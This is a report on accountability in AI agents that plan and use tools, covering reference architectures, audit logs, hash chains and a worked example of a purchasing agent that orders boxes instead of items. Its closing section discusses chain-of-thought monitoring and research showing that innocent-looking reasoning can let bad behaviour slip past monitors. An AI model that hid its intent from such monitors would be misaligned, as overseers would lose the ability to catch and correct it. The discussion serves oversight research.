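# Accountability in AI agents that plan and use tools: architectural components and the division of responsibility among agent owners, model providers and tool providers

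## Agents, the parties behind them and the meaning of accountability

An AI agent is software that uses a foundation model to plan steps towards a goal and carries them out through other software. A foundation model is a large model, such as a language model, trained on broad data so that it can serve as the base for many applications. An agent can send an email, change a customer record or place an order itself, whereas an ordinary chatbot only returns text for a person to act on. Most agents combine products from several companies. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) observed in *Towards Responsible Generative AI* that accountability for harm done by an agent may therefore be shared among its owner, the provider of its model and the providers of its tools. Accountability here means that an identifiable party must explain an action to someone entitled to ask, and bear consequences for it.

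### How an agent carries out a task

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), divides a simple agent into several parts. The model takes in text and generates more text, including plans and decisions. Standing instructions, written in ordinary language, set the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier steps or sessions. Lu and colleagues divide it into short-term memory, which fits in the context window (the text the model can take in at once), and long-term memory, which stays outside the window until a retrieval step copies some of it in. Planning produces a series of steps for the task. Tools are programs, such as a database, a web search or a payment service, that let the agent read or change things outside itself. IMDA also lists controls and logging as usual parts.

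Suppose a retailer runs a purchasing agent, and one of its buyers types in a request for 500 items at €4 each. The software around the model combines this request with the agent's instructions and any useful information from memory, such as the name of the last supplier, and passes the text to the model. The model returns a plan to check the price and then place the order. It then returns a request to use the price tool, with the product code filled in. The model cannot contact the tool itself, so a separate program, which Lu and colleagues call the task executor, makes the call. The tool's reply is added to the text that the model works from.

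The agent now starts a second agent, called a sub-agent, to place the order. IMDA calls this the supervisor pattern, in which one agent calls specialised agents much as it would any other tool. The sub-agent receives a short brief with the supplier, the quantity and the price. It has its own instructions and tools, including access to the supplier's ordering system, but it may never receive the buyer's original request. It sends the order, the confirmation goes back to the first agent, and the buyer gets a message that the job is complete. If all goes well, the retailer pays €2,000.

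How much damage an agent can do depends on its action-space, which is the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow, and on its autonomy, which is its freedom to decide how to reach the goal. IMDA treats these as separate properties. An agent that can only look up prices cannot overspend, however freely it plans, while an agent on a fixed script may have very little autonomy but a large budget. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) also distinguish the "goal autonomy" that the user keeps from the "solution autonomy" that the agent receives. The buyer decided that the retailer wanted 500 items, but nobody at the retailer decided to hand the order to a sub-agent.

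### Who can see and change what

Several parties stand behind this one order. Laws and official guidance often use other names for them, and "deployer" commonly means the agent owner.

| Party | In the purchasing example | What it can usually see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent owner | The retailer | Its purposes, its settings and the results | Instructions, connected tools, permissions, spending limits |
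| Model provider | The company that trained the model | Training methods, test results, known weaknesses | The model's behaviour in every application that uses it |
| Platform provider | The company that sold the retailer the agent product | The product's design and part of its operation | Default settings, and the controls and logs on offer |
| Tool provider | The outside company that runs the price tool | The requests that arrive and the replies that leave | The content, format and units of the replies |
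| User | The buyer | The request and the final report | The wording of the request, and sometimes an approval |
| Affected outsider | The supplier | The order | Its own response to the order, but nothing inside the agent |

Knowledge and control are split among different parties. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which the company that trains a model knows its limitations but not how customers will use it, while the business that deploys the model understands the use but may never learn of the limitations. They conclude that no single actor has a complete picture of the system.

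*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, drawing on public information and correspondence with developers but not on product testing. One is HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents by filling in templates. HubSpot cannot foresee every setting in which customers will run these agents, and customers cannot inspect the underlying model. OpenAI, by contrast, controls both the model behind ChatGPT Agent and the software around it, but has limited control over what happens when the agent uses an external tool. Support for external tools is common, with 20 of the 30 agents supporting the Model Context Protocol, a shared format for connecting agents to tools.

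One organisation can also hold more than one role. A retailer that wrote its own agent software would be both platform provider and owner, and would find it much harder to justify not knowing how the product worked. The model is the part owners are least likely to build. Nearly all the agents in the index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

### Accountability as a relation

The standard definition of accountability comes from political science. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens wanted to determine whether European Union officials were accountable, but thought the word had become too vague to help. He narrowed it to a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences.

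Each element rules out some cases. A company that publishes a report on its agents has given information to the public, but no particular forum can question it. A voluntary briefing doesn't qualify because the company has no obligation to give it. Consequences need only be possible, and they can be informal, such as a ruined reputation. Some scholars hold that reporting and debate are enough without consequences. Bovens disagrees, because the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely passing on information.

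For any given arrangement, he then asks who must answer, to whom, about what, and why they are obliged to. In the purchasing example, a manager at the retailer may have to explain to the finance director why the agent had its permissions, and the obligation comes from employment. The company behind the price tool must explain a change in its data to the retailer if a contract requires it. A court could question the manager or the company, although it employs neither. These forums apply different standards, so an answer that satisfies the finance director may fail in court.

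In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) apply Bovens's relation to language model applications. They match each actor with the records it can use to account for its conduct. For example, a model provider has its evaluation reports, and an application developer has its logs and the reasons for its design. They don't list the agent as an actor, which is correct under Bovens's definition because it is meant for people and organisations. Nobody can fine or dismiss a language model, and although it can generate a plausible explanation of what it did, Reed and colleagues point out that this explanation has no necessary connection with the truth.

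People often use "accountability" to mean four other things, and a hypothetical example from *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) shows the differences. A user asks OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, to organise project materials and send an update, and the agent sends confidential information to the wrong group.

Causal responsibility concerns what caused the leak. The plug-in that fetched the document and the user's loose wording both contributed, but this does not show that anyone behaved badly. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) makes the related point that an outcome has many causal factors, and that singling one out as "the cause" usually requires a judgement about what people ought to have done.

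An assigned duty exists before anything goes wrong. If the user's company has given an administrator the job of restricting which folders the agent can open, the administrator has that duty even when nothing leaks.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to suffer a penalty. The company might pay a client for the leak under a settlement without explaining how it happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that they miss a lot by asking only who must pay.

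Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records what happened and which component did it. A log may show that a leaked document left through the email tool at 10.42. If nobody has the right to demand an explanation, the leak is traceable but no one is accountable for it. Conversely, a manager may have to answer to a regulator but lack the records needed to explain what happened.

### The problem of many hands

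In the OpenClaw case, the fault could lie in the user's instruction, the agent's planning, the plug-in or the configuration that permitted the action. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. He thought that the usual answers, blaming the person at the top or blaming the whole group, distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge individuals by what they had caused and whether they had acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

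In his later essay, Thompson rejects the familiar excuse that someone else would have done the same thing anyway. If that excuse cleared one person, it would clear the others too, and nobody would be responsible. He concedes that even without such excuses, the damage from an oil spill or a banking collapse can seem greater than the individual mistakes combined would warrant. He would therefore put named people in charge of finding and correcting faults in the organisation's structure before the next failure. He admits that this would involve still more people, but their jobs would be clearer.

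The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem of many hands to computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) restates the four barriers to accountability that she described in 1996: many hands, treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer as though it were a moral actor, and owning software without being liable for it.

According to Bovens, a forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, its head, any member on behalf of all, or each individual for their own contribution. These strategies were made for large public organisations, and some work poorly across separate companies. A retailer, a model provider and the provider of a price tool have no common head whom a forum could summon. The forum can still treat each company as a single actor, but it must first work out which company to call.

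Planning makes the problem worse because the harmful step may have no human author. A clerk who follows a bad procedure is following something a person wrote, but a model generates an agent's plan while the task is running, and possibly no person ever reads it. Many people's judgements also shaped the model's training. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that training combines these contributions into a single set of weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. One skewed guideline can then affect every deployment at once unless something downstream catches it. The paper warns that blame may fall on the model while the people and institutions behind it escape notice.

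Tool use brings in companies that may not know the agent exists. The price tool's operator receives a request for a price and cannot tell what order, if any, will follow. Reed and colleagues add that some risks appear only in use, when technologies from different suppliers interact, and that no single supplier's decision explains them. An error from a tool or any early step can also grow. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which causes later steps to reorder far too much or too little stock.

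Sub-agents lengthen the chain of decisions. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, studied systems in which one agent plans, another executes and a third criticises the result, and describes how errors pass unnoticed from one stage to the next. A later agent may receive a figure without the doubts attached to it. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, argues that delegation among agents spreads a decision over several components, scatters the evidence and leaves it unclear who was responsible. This argument is based on an analysis of system designs and has not yet been tested on running systems. In Barrak's experiments, a structured handoff between agents markedly improved accuracy, so part of the problem is poor design that somebody could fix.

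### A purchase that goes wrong

The retailer's order can now fail in a way that involves all three. The buyer again asks for 500 items at €4 each. The price tool used to quote for single items, with a price of €4 and a unit of 1, but its provider has switched to boxes of 12 without telling anyone. The tool now returns a price of €48 and a unit of 12. That is still €4 an item, so the order appears to meet the buyer's price condition, but the unit field doesn't make clear whether a quantity of 500 means items or boxes. The model's working text marks the field as unclear, yet the agent gives the sub-agent a quantity of 500 without asking the buyer. The sub-agent orders 500 boxes, and the order goes through because the retailer has set no spending limit.

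The supplier ships 6,000 items and bills the retailer €24,000 (500 × €48). The retailer expected to pay €2,000 (500 × €4), so the excess is €22,000. Its final loss could be smaller, since it may be able to return or sell the 5,500 surplus items.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models can recognise an ambiguous question and still rarely ask for clarification. They asked even less often when the question came with retrieved material, which is arguably similar to a tool's reply. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which tool-using agents tended to invent missing inputs when they should have asked for them.

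Models differ a good deal in how readily they ask for clarification. *LHAW* (2026) gave agents long tasks with underspecified instructions and used a language model to judge the questions they asked. Among the trials with questions, GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38 per cent, while the Gemini models clarified too little in 31 per cent. Newer models have replaced these, and the exact rates will have changed. A retailer that changes the model inside its agent may still unknowingly change how often the agent stops to ask questions.

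A notice from the tool provider, a question from the agent or a spending limit of €2,500 would on its own have prevented the order for 500 boxes. All three omissions are therefore causes of the €22,000 excess, and the tool provider, the model provider and the retailer can each truthfully say that either of the other two could have prevented it.

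## A reference architecture for accountable agents

A reference architecture is a template that sets out the parts a kind of system usually needs and how they connect. Designers adapt it to their own product. Such a template would have included a place in the software for the notice, the question and the spending limit that the retailer's purchase lacked. Lu and colleagues, at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, first released a reference architecture for agents in 2023. In their view, accountability depends on traceability, so the design includes parts specifically for recording evidence.

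The reference architecture combines components and solutions that recurred across 57 studies selected from the research and industry literature on agents. It also draws on two of its designers' own projects, an agent for scientific discovery and an assistant for responsible AI. The architecture describes how people were building agents in 2023 more than how agents had failed.

### From the request to the action

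The interaction layer turns what the user wants into a goal. A passive goal creator works from the words the user types, while a proactive one also infers goals from screen recordings, mouse clicks, eye movements or gestures. A typed request for 500 items is evidence of what the retailer's buyer wanted, but if the agent infers from an open spreadsheet that stock is low, the software proposed the goal and the buyer adopts it only by confirming it. A prompt generator then fits the confirmed goal into a template, so the model receives different text from what the buyer typed, and an investigator may need both.

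The memory layer keeps the full history of events and whatever the agent has stored from earlier work. Suppose it includes a note from last year that this supplier ships in boxes. If the retrieval step missed the note, the retailer had the information but the model planned without it. A copy of the memory won't reveal this, because it doesn't show what the model received at the time.

The planning layer can produce a single path, with one next step after each step, or several options at each point. It can ask the model for the whole plan at once or query the model again at every step. These choices affect cost and quality, and also who could have stopped a bad plan. If the model produces the whole plan at once, a person can read it and refuse it before the agent acts. This isn't possible when the plan is made step by step, because the whole plan doesn't exist until the work is over. Planning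 with several options can also leave a record of the rejected ones, such as asking the buyer about the unit field.

The execution layer carries out the plan and monitors progress. Its tool selector can search a registry, a marketplace or the web, and another component can create new tools and agents from a plain-language description. The retailer chose its price tool itself. If the selector had found the tool in a marketplace, someone at the retailer would have decided to let the agent choose a tool without deciding to rely on that tool's provider.

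### The safeguards and the models

Lu and colleagues surround these layers with "responsible AI plugins", each of which helps answer a different question after something has gone wrong.

| Component | Question it helps to answer | In the failed purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous risk assessor, which measures risk while the agent runs | Did the system register the risk in time? | Whether an order at twelve times the expected cost raised a warning |
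| Black box recorder, which stores the inputs and outputs of every component | What happened, and in which component? | The tool's reply with a unit of 12, and the quantity of 500 passed to the sub-agent |
| Guardrails, which can block or change what enters or leaves a model or tool | What limits applied, and did the step break them? | The absence of a spending limit |
| Explainer, which describes the agent's abilities, limits and reasons | What reason did the agent give? | The stated reason for going ahead without asking the buyer |
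| Registry of AI bills of materials, which list components and their suppliers | Who supplied each part? | The company behind the price tool |
| Co-versioning registry, which tracks versions of models together | Which version of the model was running? | Whether the model had changed since the last order |

The explainer provides the weakest evidence, and Lu and colleagues concede that its explanations can be hard to verify. The co-versioning registry covers models and their adapted variants, so it would miss the price tool's switch to boxes. The retailer or its platform provider would normally run all these components, so a tool provider facing a claim based on the retailer's log has good reason to ask whether the log is complete.

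The last layer contains the models. An owner can rent an external model, train one further on its own data (fine-tuning), or build one from scratch. This choice affects who can explain the model's behaviour. When an owner fine-tunes an external model, both the owner and the model provider have shaped it. A retailer that built its own model would have no outside model provider to blame.

The boundary between the model and the other components may also move. *A Reference Architecture for Designing Foundation Model Based Systems* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a companion design for AI systems in general, predicts that foundation models will eventually absorb most of them. A retailer can inspect or replace a separate guardrail. If the same check were built into a rented model, the model provider would control both the check and most of the evidence about whether it had worked.

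### What the evaluation tested

To evaluate the agent architecture, Lu and colleagues matched its parts to those of two research systems from 2023. In MetaGPT, agents take the roles of staff in a software company. In HuggingGPT, a language model picks specialised models from the Hugging Face online collection and combines their results. Because both systems fitted the architecture, Lu and colleagues call it "complete and usable".

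In the paper's table, only one of the six safeguards, the explainer, has a counterpart in both MetaGPT and HuggingGPT. The table lists no black box recorder for MetaGPT and no guardrails for HuggingGPT, although according to the accompanying text both systems have both components. The table has no entries for the risk assessor, the bill of materials registry or the co-versioning registry.

Some of the counterparts were also basic. MetaGPT's guardrails are constraints that a role must follow, and the mapping includes them without a test of whether any software enforces them. HuggingGPT's recorder consists of workflow logs and chat history. The companion paper based the same conclusion, "complete and usable", on a single system, the team's own chatbot for questions about AI risk. The team was still building the chatbot's bill of materials registry.

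A mapping of this kind can show that the template has a place for the parts of a real agent, which is useful if designers want a common vocabulary. But the template was based on published agents, so it was likely to fit two more of them, and a missing recorder did not count against the result. The mapping also could not test accountability, because no harm was involved and nobody was demanding an explanation or obliged to give one.

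*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test, with five conditions for a defensible audit. An investigator must be able to recover the action, see its context (including retries and approvals), check it against a policy, trace who or what was responsible, and trust the record. The paper describes a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the action. The CSIRO table would include HuggingGPT's logs whether or not they had enough detail to reconstruct an action.

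Suppose the retailer's policy requires the agent to ask the buyer whenever a unit is unclear, and the log shows a call to the price tool followed by an order but omits the unit field. Nobody can then tell from the log whether the agent broke the policy. Nian and colleagues call such a case undecidable and show that recording more events doesn't help if every record omits the necessary field.

A log may also record which sub-agent placed the order but not which agent started that sub-agent. Even if the log records the full chain, the retailer still has to establish which company is accountable for each piece of software in it, and the architecture has no component for that.

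### Votes and roles as evidence

*Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024) extended the CSIRO work into 18 reusable designs and lists the benefits and drawbacks of each. Accountability is listed as a benefit of two designs, voting-based and role-based cooperation.

In voting-based cooperation, one agent drafts a response and asks other agents to vote on possible revisions. The first agent then amends its draft. The system records each vote under the voter's identity, so people can later "identify the accountable agents". The designer can give every agent an equal vote or weight the votes by role.

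Suppose the retailer has nine agents vote on the order, and seven approve it while two favour asking the buyer. The log proves which output each agent produced. But if all nine belong to the retailer and run on the same model, the vote adds records without adding anyone who can be questioned about the decision, because the only parties behind it are the retailer and one model provider, as with a single agent.

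Nor do seven approvals amount to seven independent opinions. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the relevant formula. Let each of N agents be right with probability p, and let ρ be the average correlation between one agent being right and another being right. The variance of the share of correct votes is then

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

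The variance shrinks towards zero as agents are added if their votes are independent (ρ = 0), but never falls below p(1 − p)ρ if they are correlated. It equals the variance of n independent votes, p(1 − p)/n, when n = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). For nine agents and an assumed correlation of 0.5, n is 1.8. The retailer's nine votes would therefore reduce the variance less than two independent votes would, and adding more agents at that correlation could not raise n above two.

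Real models do make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the 90.5 per cent of the best single model, even though for 98.4 per cent of the questions at least one model was right. Nine copies of one model would probably agree even more often.

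A vote log can still be good evidence about the people who designed the vote. Somebody at the retailer chose the number of agents, the model behind them and the majority needed. That choice involves judging how bad each kind of error would be, and *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) offers a way to set the threshold when wrongly accepting something is worse than wrongly rejecting it, or the reverse. If two agents voted to ask the buyer and the retailer's rule overrode them, the log shows that the rule discarded an available warning, while a single agent might have left no record of one.

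In role-based cooperation, a planner breaks the goal into tasks, an assigner distributes them, workers carry them out, and a creator can start new agents when no existing one is suitable. The catalogue argues that this makes accountability easier because each agent's responsibilities follow from its role. MetaGPT, one of its examples, has an architect, a project manager and an engineer. These labels can help an investigator find the stage at which an error entered, but they can also mislead people into thinking that the agents have the duties of the human jobs they are named after.

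In the failed purchase, the first agent planned and the sub-agent ordered, as their roles required, so a check for breaches of role would find nothing wrong. This may be typical of agent failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) classified failures in its own agent runs and put agents acting outside their role at 1.5 per cent, going ahead despite ambiguity at 6.8 per cent, and approving incorrect output at 9.1 per cent.

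Other faults arise between roles. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed 944 problem reports from 21 projects, including MetaGPT, and found that orchestration and execution problems were the most common. In one report about the CrewAI framework, a manager agent passed structured data where the software expected plain text. Blaming the manager agent would be of little use, since a developer had to make the two formats match.

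The catalogue is inconsistent about how adding agents affects accountability. It lists "complex accountability" as a drawback of cross-reflection, in which one agent reviews another's plan, because several agents take part, but voting and divided roles also involve several agents. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they still need ways to measure most of the benefits they list, and they suggest dividing accountability into responsibility, auditability and redressability. The benefit claimed for voting and divided roles is reasonable to expect but has not yet been measured.

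Records of votes and roles would be more informative if the agents belonged to different companies, because each record would then identify a different party. The catalogue largely omits this case. It distinguishes AI that acts on behalf of someone else from AI that plans and pursues a user's goals, and covers only the second kind, though it says the first needs thorough analysis from a governance perspective. The retailer's agent is both kinds, because it plans and also commits the retailer to pay a supplier. That commitment raises questions of authority that neither pattern addresses.

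### A framework organised around the parties

The Layered Accountability Architecture Framework (LAAF), which Chaturvedi and colleagues published in August 2026, starts from the people and organisations that may be held accountable. It has four layers, running outwards from the model. The first covers what the model is and how its provider trained it. The second covers the application, including its retrieved data, guardrails and logs. The third is human review, and the fourth covers governance, audit and redress for people who are harmed. The framework requires traceability, continuous monitoring and "role clarity" at every layer. Role clarity means that each override, change of settings or sign-off can be traced to a named individual.

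The table below sets out the framework's full pairing of actors with records, and its last column applies this to the purchase.

| Actor | Records | Layer | In the purchasing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-model provider | Model card (a summary of the model's purpose, tests and limits), evaluation reports, disclosures of systemic risk | 1 | The company that trained the model |
| Fine-tuning party | Records of further training and of drift in behaviour | 1 | Nobody, unless someone adapted the model |
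| Application developer | Application logs, reasons for the design, origin of retrieved data | 2 | The platform provider |
| Deploying organisation | Policies, allocation of roles, audit trails | 2 to 4 | The retailer |
| Domain professional | Review records and sign-off | 3 | The buyer, if the buyer had to approve the order |

Affected people and regulators stand outside the layers, as forums to which the others answer. This adds to the CSIRO design, which specifies what a recorder should store but not who must produce the record or who may demand it. LAAF also marks where the deploying organisation's authority ends. The retailer can set rules for its staff and application but cannot give orders to the model provider. It can choose another model, negotiate better terms or rely on regulation. Chaturvedi and colleagues believe accountability most often fails at this boundary, though they offer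 no count of cases.

The table has a serious gap for agents. It lists tools only among an application developer's contributions and has no row for the outside company that runs a tool. The price tool's provider would therefore have no record to produce and no layer at which it is accountable.

Chaturvedi and colleagues exclude agents from LAAF's scope. The framework assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it, but an agent may complete an action before any review. An extension to agents, they say, would need records attached to actions instead of text, advance authorisation and limits on actions in place of output review, and ways for the organisation to interrupt the system and reverse what it had done. Reversal is the hardest of these for the retailer, because undoing the order depends on whether the supplier will take back 5,500 items.

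Nobody has yet tested LAAF in use, and the LAAF paper claims no validation. The paper compares LAAF with fourteen other frameworks and studies on seven criteria and finds that only LAAF meets them all, but the criteria come from the paper's own review, and no second independent rater scored the comparison. The paper says a proper evaluation would check whether every layer is operating, whether someone can reconstruct a decision from end to end, whether human review changes outputs, and whether incidents lead to recorded changes. No instruments for measuring these things exist yet. As an easier first step, it suggests taking documented failures and identifying which layer would have intercepted each one, though it acknowledges that published accounts cannot prove what a layer would have caught.

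They also describe a case that would count against the framework, in which every record is present but someone objects to the decision rule itself. The retailer's written policy might let the agent order without asking whenever the price per item matches the request. Even if the logs were complete and a named manager had signed the policy, the finance director could still say that the policy was bad.

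## Records of what an agent planned and did

The finance director's objection to the ordering policy depends on evidence of what the agent did under it, which comes from the black box recorder. Lu and colleagues want every input, output and intermediate result in the recorder to carry a time and a location so that it can serve as evidence, but they do not specify the detailed fields. Dong, Lu and Zhu (2024) specified them in *AgentOps* after studying 17 products for monitoring agents and other language model applications. All the products could trace an agent's steps, but most concentrated on model statistics and prompt management and gave little support for recording goals, plans and tools.

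### What each record should contain

A useful log starts with the goal, both in the buyer's own words and in any rewritten form the software passed on. Dong and colleagues store the goal and constraints, such as the €4 price, with the plan. The recorder should save the plan before the agent acts on it, because a plan reconstructed afterwards would tend to match whatever happened.

For each call to the model, the recorder needs to save the complete output and the complete input, including standing instructions, retrieved memory and earlier tool replies. Running the model again can't replace this record, because the same input can produce a different output. The recorder also needs to save the model's version and settings, such as the temperature, which affects how random the output is. For each tool call, it needs to save the values the agent sent, the reply, and the tool's name, version and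 configuration.

A guardrail's record covers what it checked and whether it blocked or changed anything. Passes should be recorded too, because otherwise nobody can tell an order that passed the check from one that was never checked. A record of human approval needs the person's name, what they saw and their answer, although proving that they had the authority to approve takes further evidence. *AgentOps* describes nine types of step, including one for guardrails but none for human approval, so a designer would have to add one.

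The remaining fields place a step within the run. The step's start time and duration help establish the order of events, and a parent identifier shows which earlier step started it.

### The purchase in six entries

The retailer's failed order should leave at least the following entries. The times are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Entry | Parent | Contents | Question it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
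| 1. Request, 10:02:00 | None | The buyer's words: 500 items at €4 each | What did the buyer ask for? |
| 2. Price check, 10:02:04 | 1 | Product code sent; reply with a price of €48 and a unit of 12; tool version | What did the price tool return? |
| 3. Model call, 10:02:06 | 1 | Full input, including the tool's reply; output that marks the unit as unclear and passes on a quantity of 500; model version | Did the model's input include the unit? |
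| 4. Sub-agent started, 10:02:09 | 1 | Brief with the supplier, the price and a quantity of 500 | What information did the sub-agent receive? |
| 5. Checks, 10:02:10 | 4 | Spending limit: none set. Approval: not required | Did any control apply to the order? |
| 6. Order, 10:02:12 | 4 | 500 boxes at €48; the supplier's confirmation for €24,000 | What did the retailer commit to buy? |

Entries 2 to 4 show that the warning about the unit was lost between the model's output and the sub-agent's brief. Without entry 3, the model provider could suggest that the retailer's software had dropped the unit before the model received it. Entry 5 rules out the possibility that the retailer had set a limit that the software failed to apply.

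None of the six steps produced an error. The tool replied, the model answered and the supplier accepted the order, so an investigator searching the log for errors would find nothing. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) makes the general point that a successful response from a service isn't evidence that it was correct. It adds that failures can appear long after their origin, as when an outdated memory retrieved at step 3 causes a failure at step 18. Standard traces don't record how old a memory is, so the recorder would need an extra field for it.

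### How parent identifiers join the entries

Most monitoring products call a timed step a span and the full set of spans for one request a trace. *A²E* (2026) explains that related spans share a trace identity, and parent-child relationships connect each operation to the one that led to it. An investigator who starts from the order in entry 6 can follow the parent identifiers back to entry 4, where the sub-agent started, and then to entry 1, the buyer's request. The sub-agent never received that request, so its own records don't contain the buyer's words, but the parent identifiers connect those records to the request.

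This path skips entry 3, where the model's output passed on the quantity, because entries 3 and 4 are both children of entry 1. Dong and colleagues include a separate field for other dependencies between spans, but concede that their scheme may still miss some links and interactions. A parent identifier also shows only which step started another, which is not enough to work out which step caused the harm.

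A request can be hard to trace when agents keep separate logs. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which five agents each write their own log, so following a request requires joining the logs first. It proposes that each agent pass the trace context, which identifies the trace and the current step, to any agent it calls. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes recording each handoff as two spans, one for sending and one for receiving. The price tool's provider could record calls in the same way if the retailer sent it the identifiers. If the provider didn't keep them, the two companies would have to match their logs by time and product code, which could be difficult for a busy service.

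Companies can join their logs easily only if they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open project that publishes common formats for monitoring software, is developing such names for AI. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* would label entry 4 as an "invoke_agent" operation and entries 2 and 6 as "execute_tool". The document has separate fields for the model the software requested and the model that responded. It also warns that the provider named in a record may not be the actual one, since some services pass requests on to other companies' models. The spring 2026 version had no standard operation for a guardrail or an approval, so the retailer would have to define its own for entry 5.

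These conventions aren't final. The database company Greptime (2026) found changes to them in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, and they still had "Development" status in May. In October, the developer Fngi (2026) still described them as unstable in *Day 29｜展望*. Fngi warns that software packages may use different names for the same field, and that a dashboard that filters on an old name can omit records without reporting an error. An investigator who finds no record of an approval may therefore have searched for the wrong field name.

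### Detecting changes to the log

A log is weak evidence if its owner can edit it after a dispute begins. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint. The software calculates each fingerprint from the new record and the previous fingerprint, so each one also depends on all earlier records.

A toy function shows how this works. Take three facts from the purchase and turn each into a number x. The tool's reply, a price of 48 and a unit of 12, becomes 4,812. The quantity is 500 and the order total is 24,000. The new fingerprint is the last three digits of

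17 × (previous fingerprint + x),

starting from a previous fingerprint of 0. Now suppose that someone at the retailer changes the reply to a price of 4 and a unit of 01, so that the tool provider appears to have misquoted the price. The first number becomes 401.

| Record | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's reply | 17 × (0 + 4,812) = 81,804, giving 804 | 17 × (0 + 401) = 6,817, giving 817 |
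| Quantity | 17 × (804 + 500) = 22,168, giving 168 | 17 × (817 + 500) = 22,389, giving 389 |
| Order total | 17 × (168 + 24,000) = 410,856, giving 856 | 17 × (389 + 24,000) = 414,613, giving 613 |

If the employee changes only the reply, it no longer matches its stored fingerprint of 804. Replacing 804 with 817 creates a mismatch at the quantity, and correcting that creates another at the order total. The employee could instead recalculate the whole chain, ending with 613. That would hide the change unless someone outside the retailer already held the original final fingerprint, 856.

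So the retailer has to deposit its fingerprints with an outsider before anyone has a motive to change the log. Lu and colleagues suggest a blockchain, which is in effect a hash chain copied onto many computers so that no single company can rewrite it unnoticed. Real systems also need a far stronger function. The toy function has only a thousand possible fingerprints, so a forger could easily find a false record that matches one. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with a standard function such as SHA-256.

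A hash chain cannot show that a record was true when the software wrote it. If a fault in the retailer's software stored a unit of 1 when the tool returned 12, the chain would protect the false value. Comparing the entry with the tool provider's log, or checking it against a digital signature that the tool attached to each reply, might reveal the error.

The chain also cannot reveal an event that was never logged. According to *ExecWeave* (2026), current monitoring products focus on the behaviour of software that developers have instrumented, meaning that they have added code to record what it does. If the sub-agent placed an order through a program without that code, the log might have no entry for the order, and the chain would still be intact. Such gaps seem common, since *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, describes agent systems' logs and traces as often unreliable,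 incomplete or lacking in meaning.

### Actions and reasons

Entry 3 contains an action, passing on a quantity of 500, and working text that marks the unit as unclear. The text may not be the agent's reason for the action, because an accurate copy of it proves only that the model generated it. It is therefore useful to keep the two separate. *AgentTrace* (2026), a logging framework, does this by separating operational records from cognitive ones, which hold the model's reasoning.

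Suppose the finance director asks the next day why the agent didn't query the unit. The explainer could give the log to a model and ask for a reason, but the answer would be a new output, and it might be no more than a sensible reading of the log that the director could have made without help. The working text from entry 3 is better evidence because it existed before the order and the model could draw on it as it continued.

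Researchers disagree more about how long such text will remain useful than about whether it is useful now. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that overseers could look for an intent to misbehave by reading a model's chain of thought, the text it generates while working on a problem. The paper described this method as promising but imperfect, since some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. It also warned that the method might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. In September 2026, Brodsky's *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* reported on new research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

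The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has examined the trend in its tests of new models before release. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces the institute's May 2026 report, based on 25 expert interviews, on how oversight could degrade, including the investigation of incidents. The December follow-up, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), found that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. In the accompanying *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some were weakening faster than they had anticipated.

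AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A monitor might catch an oversized order from the amount alone, even if the reasoning text were useless. Reasoning text can also help a monitor catch misconduct without fully explaining what drove the output. The AISI findings are a good reason for the retailer to rely more on recorded actions, but they don't show how often a stated reason is wrong.

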